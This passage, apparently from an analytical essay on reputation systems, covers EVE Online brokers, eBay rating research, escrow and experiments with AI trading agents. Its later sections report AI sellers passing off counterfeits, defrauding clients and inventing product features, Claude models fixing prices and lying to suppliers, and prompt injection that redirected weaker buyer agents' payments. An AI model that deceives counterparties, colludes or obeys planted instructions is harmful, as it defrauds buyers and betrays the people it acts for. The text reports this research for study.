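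He told Engadget's *EVE Online Community Spotlight* (2008) that, as far as he knew, nobody had pulled off a scam in the sale of a mothership, one of these giant ships, for close to a year. He also worked for known scammers, who could not otherwise have bought such ships because nobody trusted them. A trusted broker can thus let people with bad reputations trade, but this also makes a bad reputation less of a handicap.

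Chribba's service protected the payment but not the buyer. In one early sale, the Guiding Hand Social Club drained the energy of the ship it was selling so that the ship could not escape. The buyer boarded and immediately disconnected. Chribba could not tell whether the buyer had got away, but the seller was pressing him for the money and he did not know what else to do, so he released the 20 billion ISK. When the buyer reconnected, four ships arrived and held the purchased ship to ransom. Chribba had to judge whether the sale was complete without being able to see that the sellers had drained the ship.

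Brokers were also targets. EVE News 24 (2014) reported that the alliance Pandemic Legion staged a fake sale to lure Chribba into an ambush and destroy his ship. He congratulated them, promised to take precautions, continued to broker their trades and agreed to handle the sale of his own character's corpse.

In 2016 CCP introduced stations where giant ships could dock, which allowed players to exchange them automatically by contract. Chribba, the most trusted man in EVE, had worked as a paid intermediary in sales of these ships, and had always sent clients to contracts when those would do the job. He told PC Gamer that the new stations killed his trade in giant ships "overnight". Hardly anyone wanted to pay for an intermediary once contracts could handle the exchange.

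### Opening a recruit's records

Automatic exchange does not help a corporation decide whom to admit. For years, corporations asked applicants for a *key*, a code that let its holder read a player's records on CCP Games' servers but not control the account. CCP's *Power to the End User* says this had become the standard way to check recruits.

A full key showed everything the player owned, along with their payments, messages and contacts (CCP Stillman, 2010, *API Security*). It also revealed the other characters on the same account. Recruiters looked for unexplained income, attacks on former colleagues and characters the applicant had not mentioned. The records came directly from CCP, so they were harder for an applicant to fake than a website or a spreadsheet.

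But a key covered only one account, so a patient spy could open another and keep its records clean. Some recruiters doubted that the checks caught serious spies, and used them mainly to confirm what applicants said in conversation. The long infiltrations that ended in theft show that good records did not guarantee loyalty. Corporations kept asking for keys, but this is only weak evidence that they found them useful, because asking took almost no effort.

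Honest applicants bore most of the burden. A recruiter could read their messages, which might include their friends' war plans, and could pass the key to someone else. The original keys also worked until the player replaced them. CCP therefore designed new keys that could be limited to some of a player's records or to a single character, and that lasted between an hour and a year.

Someone with a key to a single character could not see the other characters on the same account. After CCP retired the keys altogether, a recruiter in the forum thread *What do you usually check before accepting a new char* assumed that he could no longer see an applicant's other characters. Recruiters lost an easy way to check whether an applicant was also someone they had reason to distrust, though applicants gained privacy.

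## What data and experiments from online marketplaces show about ratings

EVE's recruiters and investors seldom learned how often their checks failed, because nobody kept count. Online marketplaces record every sale and rating, and researchers have used those records, along with some experiments, to measure how ratings affect trade between strangers. The most studied marketplace is eBay, where buyers normally pay before the seller ships the goods. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) followed 1,000 sellers there for five months and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once.

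### The price of an established name

Sellers with good ratings often charge more, but they may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. To separate these effects, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had one person sell similar goods under different names. The seller, co-author John Swanson, dealt in vintage postcards and had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names with no ratings. He offered the two lots about two weeks apart, with the same starting price and service.

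Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to 19%. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the interest in lots listed under his established name and 11% of the interest in those under the new names, so part of the premium may reflect their own experience with him.

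A seller earning a premium of $1.23 per sale would need about 12 sales to make as much extra as they would gain by keeping one buyer's $15 and not mailing the cards. The experiment also shows how easily one person could run several identities on eBay. Swanson used eight at once, with different page designs and email addresses, and no bidder gave any sign of noticing.

A follow-up experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints on each, saying the goods were not as described. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair under a name with complaints and the other under a name without any. He sold 14 lots under the names with complaints and 16 under the others, and the complaints did not noticeably lower the prices.

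A test with 35 pairs could easily miss a modest effect. Buyers had good reason to take such complaints seriously. In eBay's 1999 records, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaints received a complaint on 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint.

Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click through to read the details. A program can read a seller's whole record in an instant, so AI agents may be less likely to miss complaints, if the record is accurate and they are instructed to check it.

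### Strangers with records and long-term partners

In a real marketplace, researchers cannot easily see what would happen without ratings. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, built three small markets in a laboratory with 144 students. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer decided whether to send a seller 35 cents for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. If the buyer paid, the seller could ship the item, at a cost of 20 cents, or keep the money and send nothing.

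In the *strangers* market, buyers knew nothing about a seller's past and never met the same seller twice. In the *feedback* market, they met each seller only once but saw everything that seller had done with earlier orders. In the *partners* market, the same two people traded throughout. Buyers sent money 37% of the time in the strangers market, 56% in the feedback market and 83% in the partners market. The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market.

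Feedback worked less well than partnership, although standard game theory predicts that it should work equally well because buyers in both markets can see how the seller has behaved. The results for the feedback market suggest one reason for the difference. Buyers started each round with 35 cents, which they kept if they did not buy. If they bought, they ended up with either an item worth 50 cents or nothing, so buying made them better off on average only if the seller shipped more than 70% of the time.

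| Seller's record in the feedback market | Buyer's average result | Implied rate of shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped the last order | 40 cents | 80% |
| No orders yet | 31 cents | 62% |
| Did not ship the last order | 17 cents | 34% |

Buyers who tried a new seller lost four cents on average, and what they learned helped only later buyers. In the partners market, the buyer who took the first risk also benefited from what it revealed, and buying from a new seller returned 40 cents on average. Buyers in an open market of strangers therefore tend to try too few new sellers, unless those sellers charge less or someone else pays for the test.

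In the feedback market, buyers whose last seller had cheated them were also less willing to trust the next one, even if that seller had a good record. Honest sellers therefore lost some business because of other sellers' fraud.

Trade in the feedback and partners markets held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed. Everyone knew that the market would close after round 30, and in theory a known end date makes trust unravel backwards from the last round, so that nobody trades at all. The students seem to have protected their reputations for as long as they were useful.

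Sellers in the strangers market shipped about 36% of the orders they had been paid for, although they gained nothing by it and no later buyer would find out. That was not enough to keep the market going, and buyers' trust fell steadily from round to round. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, concluded that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy could not sustain trade without a feedback system. An AI seller's honesty depends on its training and instructions, so the 36% figure is no guide to how AI agents would behave.

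Conditions in the laboratory were also more favorable to ratings than those in real markets. The computer recorded every order truthfully, nobody could change names, and buyers did not have to write anything. On a real site, feedback can be false, users can change names, and buyers can fail to leave feedback at all.

### What happens after the first bad rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled histories for a panel of eBay sellers. Sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. After ten weeks of that decline, a seller would have about a quarter of the sales that continued growth would have brought. Later negative ratings came 25% faster than the first but had much less effect.

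This looks very different from Swanson's experiment, in which complaints had no visible effect. One reason may be a difference in what buyers could see. eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, cited by Resnick and colleagues, found that negative ratings affected prices only after that change. But the bad ratings in the panel were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the fall in sales. A seller who is losing interest in the business may ship goods late, which leads to complaints, and list fewer of them, which reduces sales.

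Later complaints arrive faster, which suggests that sellers put in less effort once their record is no longer spotless. They have already lost the most valuable part of that record, so one more complaint does little further harm. A rating system with a very heavy penalty for the first mistake may therefore leave sellers with little reason to avoid the next one.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. They may have cheated because they had no future sales to protect, or they may have run into trouble, disappointed their customers and given up. The published figures do not separate the two explanations, but either way a recent run of complaints is a warning to buyers.

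In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu noted that sellers who left might return under a new identity. They also argued that good sellers had the most to gain from building up ratings through purchases before starting to sell. At the time, eBay combined the ratings a person earned as a buyer and as a seller. Buyers can earn good ratings at little risk by paying promptly for cheap items, so part of a seller's score could come from behaviour that is weak evidence of whether they ship what they sell.

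Most of the sellers in these studies were individuals or small businesses. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's main sample, the median seller sold 76 items in five months. Someone who packs that many parcels can run only a limited number of shops, and may depend on one of them for a living. A firm that runs thousands of selling programs can let some names collect bad ratings while others stay clean, because it doesn't depend on any one name for its income. We therefore can't tell from eBay data how well ratings would restrain such a firm. The premium and the fall in sales after a complaint measure how buyers respond to ratings, and would restrain other kinds of sellers to the same degree only if those sellers cared as much about each name.

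### Why nearly all ratings are good

Resnick and Zeckhauser examined 36,233 sales of items listed on eBay on one day in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in just over half of them, although they had nothing to gain from doing so. Of these ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.6% were negative and 0.3% were neutral. The most common complaint in the 111 negative comments was that the buyer had paid and received nothing.

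The ratings were still informative. Resnick and Zeckhauser used sellers' earlier records to estimate the chance of a negative or neutral rating on the next sale. It was 1.9% for a newcomer, 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and three complaints. eBay displayed the last two sellers' scores as 100 and 97, even though the second seller's risk was about three times as high. A buyer who used the full record to skip the riskier half of the listings would have avoided more than four-fifths of the sales that ended in a complaint.

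A marketplace can have few complaints even when many buyers are disappointed. Resnick and Zeckhauser worked through an example in which 10% of sales disappoint the buyer. Given how rare negative ratings were, disappointed buyers would be only about 3% as likely to complain as satisfied buyers were to leave praise. At that rate, a seller who cheated in half of their sales could collect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative one.

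One reason for the silence was fear of retaliation, since sellers could rate buyers too and many waited to see what the buyer wrote. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day, while those who returned a positive one took about three days. Bad ratings mattered to buyers because many of them also sold things, and the ratings counted against them as sellers.

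Matching complaints do not always mean retaliation, because a botched sale can annoy both sides. But that makes it harder to explain the timing of the complaints, or why the two sides' ratings agreed much more closely when the seller rated second than when the buyer did. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay sales, many times the share that drew a complaint.

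Blind feedback, which hides each rating until both sides have submitted theirs, makes retaliation harder. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, switched to blind feedback in 2005. The correlation between the ratings that clients and programmers gave each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings, and the average rating hardly changed. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also used blind feedback, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Brazil's postal and payment services may account for some of that gap.

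Bolton and colleagues compared the systems under equal conditions in an experiment with 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller chose its quality after receiving the winner's money. With open ratings like eBay's, low quality and badly matched sales wasted more than half the possible gains from trade. Adding a separate rating that only buyers could give, and that the seller did not see before responding, increased the gains by 27%. Blind feedback increased them by 16%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

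Under both alternatives, buyers judged mediocre goods more harshly, and sellers had more reason to supply good ones. But with blind feedback, buyers rated 68% of purchases, down from about 80%, probably because they could no longer use a good rating to invite one in return. None of the systems stopped quality from falling towards zero as the last round approached.

eBay added a buyers-only rating in 2007 and took away sellers' power to leave negative ratings the next year. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers who had been among the worst rated before the 2008 change tended to get better ratings afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. They measured this with the buyers-only ratings, which eBay published only as moving averages, so that a seller could not tell who had given which mark. Buyers had therefore been able to criticise safely even before the change, and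 less fear of retaliation would in any case have lowered the marks. Some poorly rated sellers would have improved by luck alone, but quality rose across the marketplace as well, which suggests that sellers took more care once buyers could complain openly.

Even without retaliation, unhappy buyers often say nothing. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, note that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, a bias that Nosko and Tadelis had documented on eBay. Nosko and Tadelis used this silence to assess sellers by dividing each seller's positive ratings by their total sales. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales with no negative ratings, but one has 70 positive ratings and the other has 40. Both have 100% positive ratings, but the second seller's customers were probably less happy.

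Buyers can still use biased ratings to sort sellers fairly quickly if they know how to interpret them. In a model matched to eBay data and a survey of its users, 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This result assumes that a seller's quality stays the same, which is less likely for an AI agent than for a shopkeeper.

Ratings can also become less informative over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied this *rating inflation* on an online labour market, where average public ratings rose for years while the ratings clients gave in private did not keep pace. They attribute this to clients' reluctance to harm the workers they rate. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does real damage, so a mildly disappointed client gives five. This raises the average further and puts more pressure on the next client to do the same.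 Bad ratings deter careless work because they harm the worker, but that harm also makes clients reluctant to give them.

An AI buyer need not feel sorry for a seller or fear revenge, so it could rate every purchase, including the disappointing ones. That would remove much of the bias in ratings. But its behavior depends on how its developers built it, and a model trained to be agreeable might also give everyone five stars.

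### Sellers who pay for praise

Requiring a purchase before a review makes fake praise more expensive than it was in Second Life, where ratings required no purchase, but a seller can refund the buyer. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied a large market for refunded reviews, in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and was refunded by the seller outside Amazon's system, so Amazon saw a genuine sale to a real customer.

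Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, as one would expect if the fake reviews had overstated the products' quality. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but often too late to prevent the extra sales. Honest customers eventually correct the ratings, but only after some of them have bought a poor product. A seller who plans to abandon the listing or the name by then loses little from the correction.

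The main cost of such a review is the refunded product, since the reviewer writes only a few lines. Language models make the writing less work and fakes harder to spot by their wording, but they do not reduce the cost of the goods. That cost nearly disappears when the product is a data sheet that a seller can deliver for almost nothing. A seller that buys its own data sheet is only paying itself, so a rule that only paying customers may leave a rating does little to prevent fake ones.

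### Guarantees and the risk of whoever holds the money

A marketplace can also promise to refund buyers itself, which gives them less need to find a seller they trust. eBay does this if goods don't arrive or don't match their description, and it can then recover the money from the seller. It also awards a badge to sellers who meet its standards. *Reputation and Regulations*, a 2016 analysis of eBay data, found that the refund guarantee reduced the extra amount buyers paid to sellers with a badge.

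Sellers offered better quality after the guarantee came in, and more of the poor ones left, although this change might seem to weaken sellers' reasons for being careful. Under the guarantee, a bad sale immediately cost the seller money. The guarantee also protected buyers who chose an unknown seller, which made entry easier for honest newcomers. These effects depend on eBay's ability to decide disputes and charge the seller. If a seller has already withdrawn the money and cannot be found, eBay has to cover the loss.

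Buyers and sellers also have to trust whoever runs the guarantee, and pseudonymous drug markets show what can happen if they can't hold that party to account. These sites operate on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their location. Customers pay in bitcoin and can't sue over a missing parcel, so the sites copied eBay's ratings and added escrow, in which the operator held each payment until the buyer confirmed delivery or a dispute ended. Ratings and escrow gave dealers a reason to deliver and let strangers trade illegal goods by post.

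In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, one of the largest of these markets, closed the site and disappeared with the bitcoin in escrow. The dealers' ratings offered no protection against this kind of theft. Escrow had protected buyers and sellers from each other, but it did so by giving control of their money to operators whom they had to trust but could not identify.

How much an operator can steal depends partly on how long the market holds each payment. If a market charges a 4% commission and holds each payment for two weeks, then at any moment it holds two weeks' sales, which equals 50 weeks of commission. If it releases payments after two days, the sum falls to 50 days of commission.

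Bitcoin also allows an escrow in which any two of three parties, the buyer, the seller and the market's operator, must sign before the money moves, so the operator cannot take it alone. The operator still decides disputes, so one who secretly works with a seller, or is one, has the two signatures needed to rob a buyer. But the operator would have to steal from one order at a time, and the victims would start complaining after the first few thefts.

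## Experiments with AI agents as buyers and sellers

Most of the evidence on online ratings comes from human traders, who may hold back a complaint because they fear revenge or feel sorry for the seller. Researchers have begun to use AI models as both buyers and sellers in simulated markets to see whether ratings and deposits work on them too.

### Ratings and warrants in a simulated market

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market called TruthMarketTwin with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, a seller had $18 to make goods, which cost $4 per high-quality item and $2 per low-quality one. Sellers could describe an item however they liked, and the market set the price at $8 if they called it high quality and $3 if they didn't. A high-quality item was worth $12 to buyers and a low-quality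 one $4, but buyers found out which they had only after paying.

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers up or down. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant by staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could then pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

| What the seller does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
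| Sells a high-quality item as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a low-quality item as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a low-quality item as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a cheating seller who offers warrants earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars per item. Once *p* is above a quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns.

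Lei and colleagues ran each version five times, with these average results per run:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and buyers and sellers both gained. Most of the buyers' extra gain came from honest high-quality sales, which rose from 216 to about 365 per run.

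It is less clear why the warrants helped. They were optional, and buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, with or without a warrant. A seller could have left the warrant off its counterfeits and kept the full $6. The reported profits are exactly what these sales would produce if no seller forfeited a warrant, so either sellers who cheated left it off or buyers didn't challenge them. The instructions may have mattered more than the deposits, since sellers in the warrant market had read what a false claim could cost them.

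The experiment was also a poor test of ratings. Because every item sold at a fixed price, a bad rating did not reduce a seller's earnings. Nine counterfeits would have earned a seller $54 in a round, compared with $16 for four honest high-quality items, so a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated from the start. GPT-4o cheated much less, perhaps because its instructions suggested that a better rating might attract more buyers.

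Cheating under ratings alone also varied widely. The paper reports about 132 counterfeit listings per run in this market, which doesn't match the 45.8 counterfeit sales if every listing sold. When the researchers let sellers talk to each other and posted bad financial news in their channel, counterfeits under ratings alone fell to between 7 and 10 per run. These differences are as large as the apparent effect of warrants, and five runs are too few to explain them.

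With warrants, counterfeits fell from 7.4 to zero when the bad news was higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was an urgent debt. When it was a price war, they fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, which is well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition reduces profit margins. But the market still fixed all prices and costs, so only the message changed. The result shows how GPT-4o reacted to reading about a price war, and a real one might affect sellers differently.

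### What the sellers said and what they did

The researchers also interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only market every round, without letting them remember the questions. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, every seller chose, every time, to sell low quality for a last profit. When sellers were told, truthfully or not, that they had many bad reviews because of their past fraud, 63% of the answers favoured starting again under a new identity.

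These answers were about hypothetical situations. Sellers could reset their identities from a certain round onwards, but they did so only 10.6 times per 100-turn run. About 17% of the items they sold as high quality were counterfeit. The interviews show that GPT-4o recognises a chance to cheat when a question describes one, but they are weak evidence that it was planning to cheat.

The questions may also have been leading. They offered a choice between an exploitative option and an honest one, and often mentioned the profit from exploitation. One was whether sellers would cut their prices to build a reputation quickly, although sellers could not set prices. Even the basic instructions gave sellers profit as their sole objective and showed what they would earn by passing off low-quality goods as high-quality ones.

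The sellers' written reasoning during the game is better evidence of an end effect, because nobody had prompted them about the end. When they sold counterfeits with only ratings in place, they discussed deception more in the last three rounds. Human sellers on eBay likewise drew more complaints just before they left. With warrants, the AI sellers did not discuss deception more in the last rounds.

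Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested warrants on human buyers in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, running about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 people. The AI sellers deceived the buyers, but warrants, which ask sellers to stake money on their claims, limited the deception. Lei and colleagues add that honest sellers' profits also rose. The two papers share an author and a warrant design, so their agreement is not fully independent.

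In TruthMarketTwin, the program that ran the market had access to the true quality of every item, so a justified challenge always succeeded, but a buyer of data cannot be sure that a justified challenge will succeed.

### Paying experts whose work is hard to judge

Economists call services like car repair *credence goods* because a customer can tell whether the car runs, but may never learn whether it needed the expensive repair. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play four expert sellers and four consumers in such a market.

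Half the consumers' problems were meant to be serious and half minor. An expensive treatment cost the expert $6 and fixed either kind, while a cheap one cost $2 and fixed only minor problems. Consumers had to pay whether or not the treatment worked, and gained $10 only if it did. Consumers who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

When the players met only once, consumers mostly stayed away unless the rules forced experts to solve the problem or the researchers had told experts to maximise both sides' joint payoff. Every consumer took part when the rules forced experts to solve the problem. But that requirement was built into the game, so the result shows the value of liability that always works and gives little evidence about how to enforce it.

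Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most consumers entered the market. In some versions, consumers could recognise experts they had used before, and in some they could also see which treatment an expert had given. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Experts | Anonymous | Recognisable | Recognisable, treatment visible |
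|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 2% |

Being recognisable made little difference to the AI experts, partly because consumers did not punish experts who cheated. The consumers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to low-priced experts even when they were losing money. Seeing the treatment helped human consumers a good deal. In theory, buyers who can see the treatment can infer an expert's intentions by checking which treatment earns the expert more, but the GPT-5.1 consumers did not do this.

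The effects on income are harder to interpret. Total income was higher with recognisable experts when experts had no stated goal, and lower when they were told to maximise their own payoff. But if half the problems were serious and experts always gave the cheap treatment, the whole market could earn at most about $12 a round on average. Erlei and Meub report about $15 for anonymous experts, who almost always gave the cheap treatment. Consumers in that version probably had fewer serious problems than intended, so income differences between versions may partly reflect luck.

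Adding one sentence about fairness to the experts' instructions nearly eliminated this kind of fraud, and no form of reputation in the experiment came close to that effect. But these experts also gave the expensive treatment for minor problems more often than experts with a selfish goal or no goal. And in an open market, the seller's principal writes the instructions and buyers cannot see them.

Consumers in this game also learned only from their own visits. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) examines whether public gossip can spread such knowledge among self-interested AI agents without a central rating authority. In its system, ALIGN, one component of each agent publishes judgments of behaviour the agent has witnessed, and another decides how to act using all published judgments and the agent's own memories. The goal is *indirect reciprocity*, in which an agent helps those who have helped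 others.

But self-interested agents also choose what to publish. They could post false judgments, as the gangs in The Sims Online did, but faster and under more names.

### Penalties that need an explanation

A rating can deter a seller only if the seller connects its losses with its own conduct. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI merchants that wrote listings for products from real brands' catalogues. Each merchant knew some of a product's features and could see its rivals' listings. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features merchants added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Stricter wording and ethical appeals made little difference.

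The researchers then lowered merchants' ratings in response to simulated complaints. In each round, a rating lost

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, *c* sets the overall severity, and *τ* is a rate of complaints that the system forgives. Even honest merchants draw some mistaken complaints, so the researchers set *τ* at 7.5%, above the assumed 5% of satisfied buyers who complain. The factor *λ*, about 3.6, makes excess complaints cost a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about one probably stands for more deception.

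Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a simple penalty for every complaint. A liar could try to keep complaints against it just below *τ*, but models told to do this lied too much and lost their ratings.

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest when the system also sent them a short note after their rating fell, reminding them to reconsider what might have hurt their rating and sales. When merchants kept this note in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note sent at the same moments had almost no effect.

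This is a problem for theories of reputation, which assume that traders notice when cheating costs them money. The penalty still protected buyers, because merchants with low ratings made fewer sales. But whether a merchant learned from its losses depended on a note in its instructions. The merchant's principal usually controls those instructions, even where the marketplace controls the ratings. A principal losing sales has a reason to add such a note, unless they plan to abandon the merchant's name soon.

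### How AI buyers choose

Ratings and warrants also depend on buyers using them sensibly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by Microsoft researchers, AI assistants ordered from simulated restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses advertised with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about rivals. Others used *prompt injection*, planting text that looks like an instruction so that the model reading it will obey. One such instruction was that customers' agents must always choose a particular restaurant.

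Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, was almost immune to all of these tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the most forceful planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Every buyer in TruthMarketTwin also ran on GPT-4o, so newer models might use ratings and warrants better than the buyers in that experiment did.

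Even models that resisted tricks often failed to compare offers carefully. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. This may help explain why most models made worse purchases when a search returned more businesses. With Claude Sonnet 4, customers' total gains fell by 65% when the number of results rose from 3 to 100.

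A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer gives sellers a reason to answer quickly and much less reason to earn a good record. A cheat with a new name and a fast server could win business before a reliable seller has replied. This experiment does not show whether bad experiences would make the assistants more patient, because they could not learn from past purchases.

AI buyers also have trouble with false claims that are relevant to the purchase. Yang and colleagues offered four models the same product with an honest description and with one that included invented features. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the version with invented features at least 95% of the time. Gemini had mostly ignored fake restaurant awards, but an award does not help a customer who has asked for a particular dish at a low price. A jacket would be better if it really were waterproof, and even a more capable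 model could not have checked that claim from the two descriptions alone.

A trader can get a bad deal without being lied to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who later exchanged the goods in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, and others by the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

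People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. The traders were colleagues who knew they would meet, so the trial shows little about fraud. But it suggests that ratings can miss bad deals, because a buyer who doesn't know that their agent overpaid has no reason to complain.

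### Whether newer models cheat less

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has run trading contests with more recent models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in that version.

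Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deceptive negotiating tactics, but that the newer Claude Fable 5 used them again. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

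In July 2026 the company had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. The record profit of $11,182 that the article attributes to this conduct came from tests in which Opus 5 ran a business alone. In the contest, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. The day after the contest, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

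Customers benefit from the lower price when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement, so breaking one is different from cheating them. Lying to suppliers is closer to the fraud that data buyers have to worry about. The contest also scored models only on their final bank balance, so its results are better evidence of how they behave when only money counts than of how they would treat a client who instructs them to be honest.

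Newer models are harder to fool with planted instructions and irrelevant boasts than GPT-4o and small open models, but there is no similar evidence that they cheat less. GPT-5.1 defrauded its clients far more often than GPT-4o did, but the two models played different games, so the comparison does not establish a trend. GPT-5.1 also almost stopped giving the cheap treatment for serious problems when its instructions asked for fairness, so a buyer who knows which model a seller uses still knows little about how that seller will behave.

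## Ratings and identities in the first open registry for AI agents

TruthMarketTwin had ten buyers, and a seller could not create more to give itself good ratings. An agent's owner can create extra raters under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public registries of AI agents, because any blockchain account may rate any agent and anyone can open more accounts. The first registries went live in January 2026. Their records are public, so outsiders can check who registered agents, who rated them and, to some extent, whether payments were made.

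### What a rating contains

An owner can create an entry in the identity registry without linking it to a file that describes the agent, and add the link later. A rating in the reputation registry contains:

- the agent's number and the reviewer's account
- a value, positive or negative, with up to 18 decimal places
- up to two tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime"
- an optional link to a file with details of the job, which can include proof of payment

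A reviewer can revoke a rating but not erase it. Anyone can post a reply to a rating, for instance to show that the buyer got a refund. The software rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage the agent, but it cannot detect the owner's other accounts.

Earlier versions were stricter. In the first draft, which Ethereum published in August 2025, an agent that accepted a job also authorised the client to rate it. The October version kept this permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The permission only partly prevented spam, since a dishonest owner could authorise their own accounts. It also let a seller who planned to cheat a client prevent a bad rating by declining to sign. The version in use has neither the permission nor the limit. Cheated buyers can now complain without the seller's consent, but people who never bought anything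 can also leave ratings.

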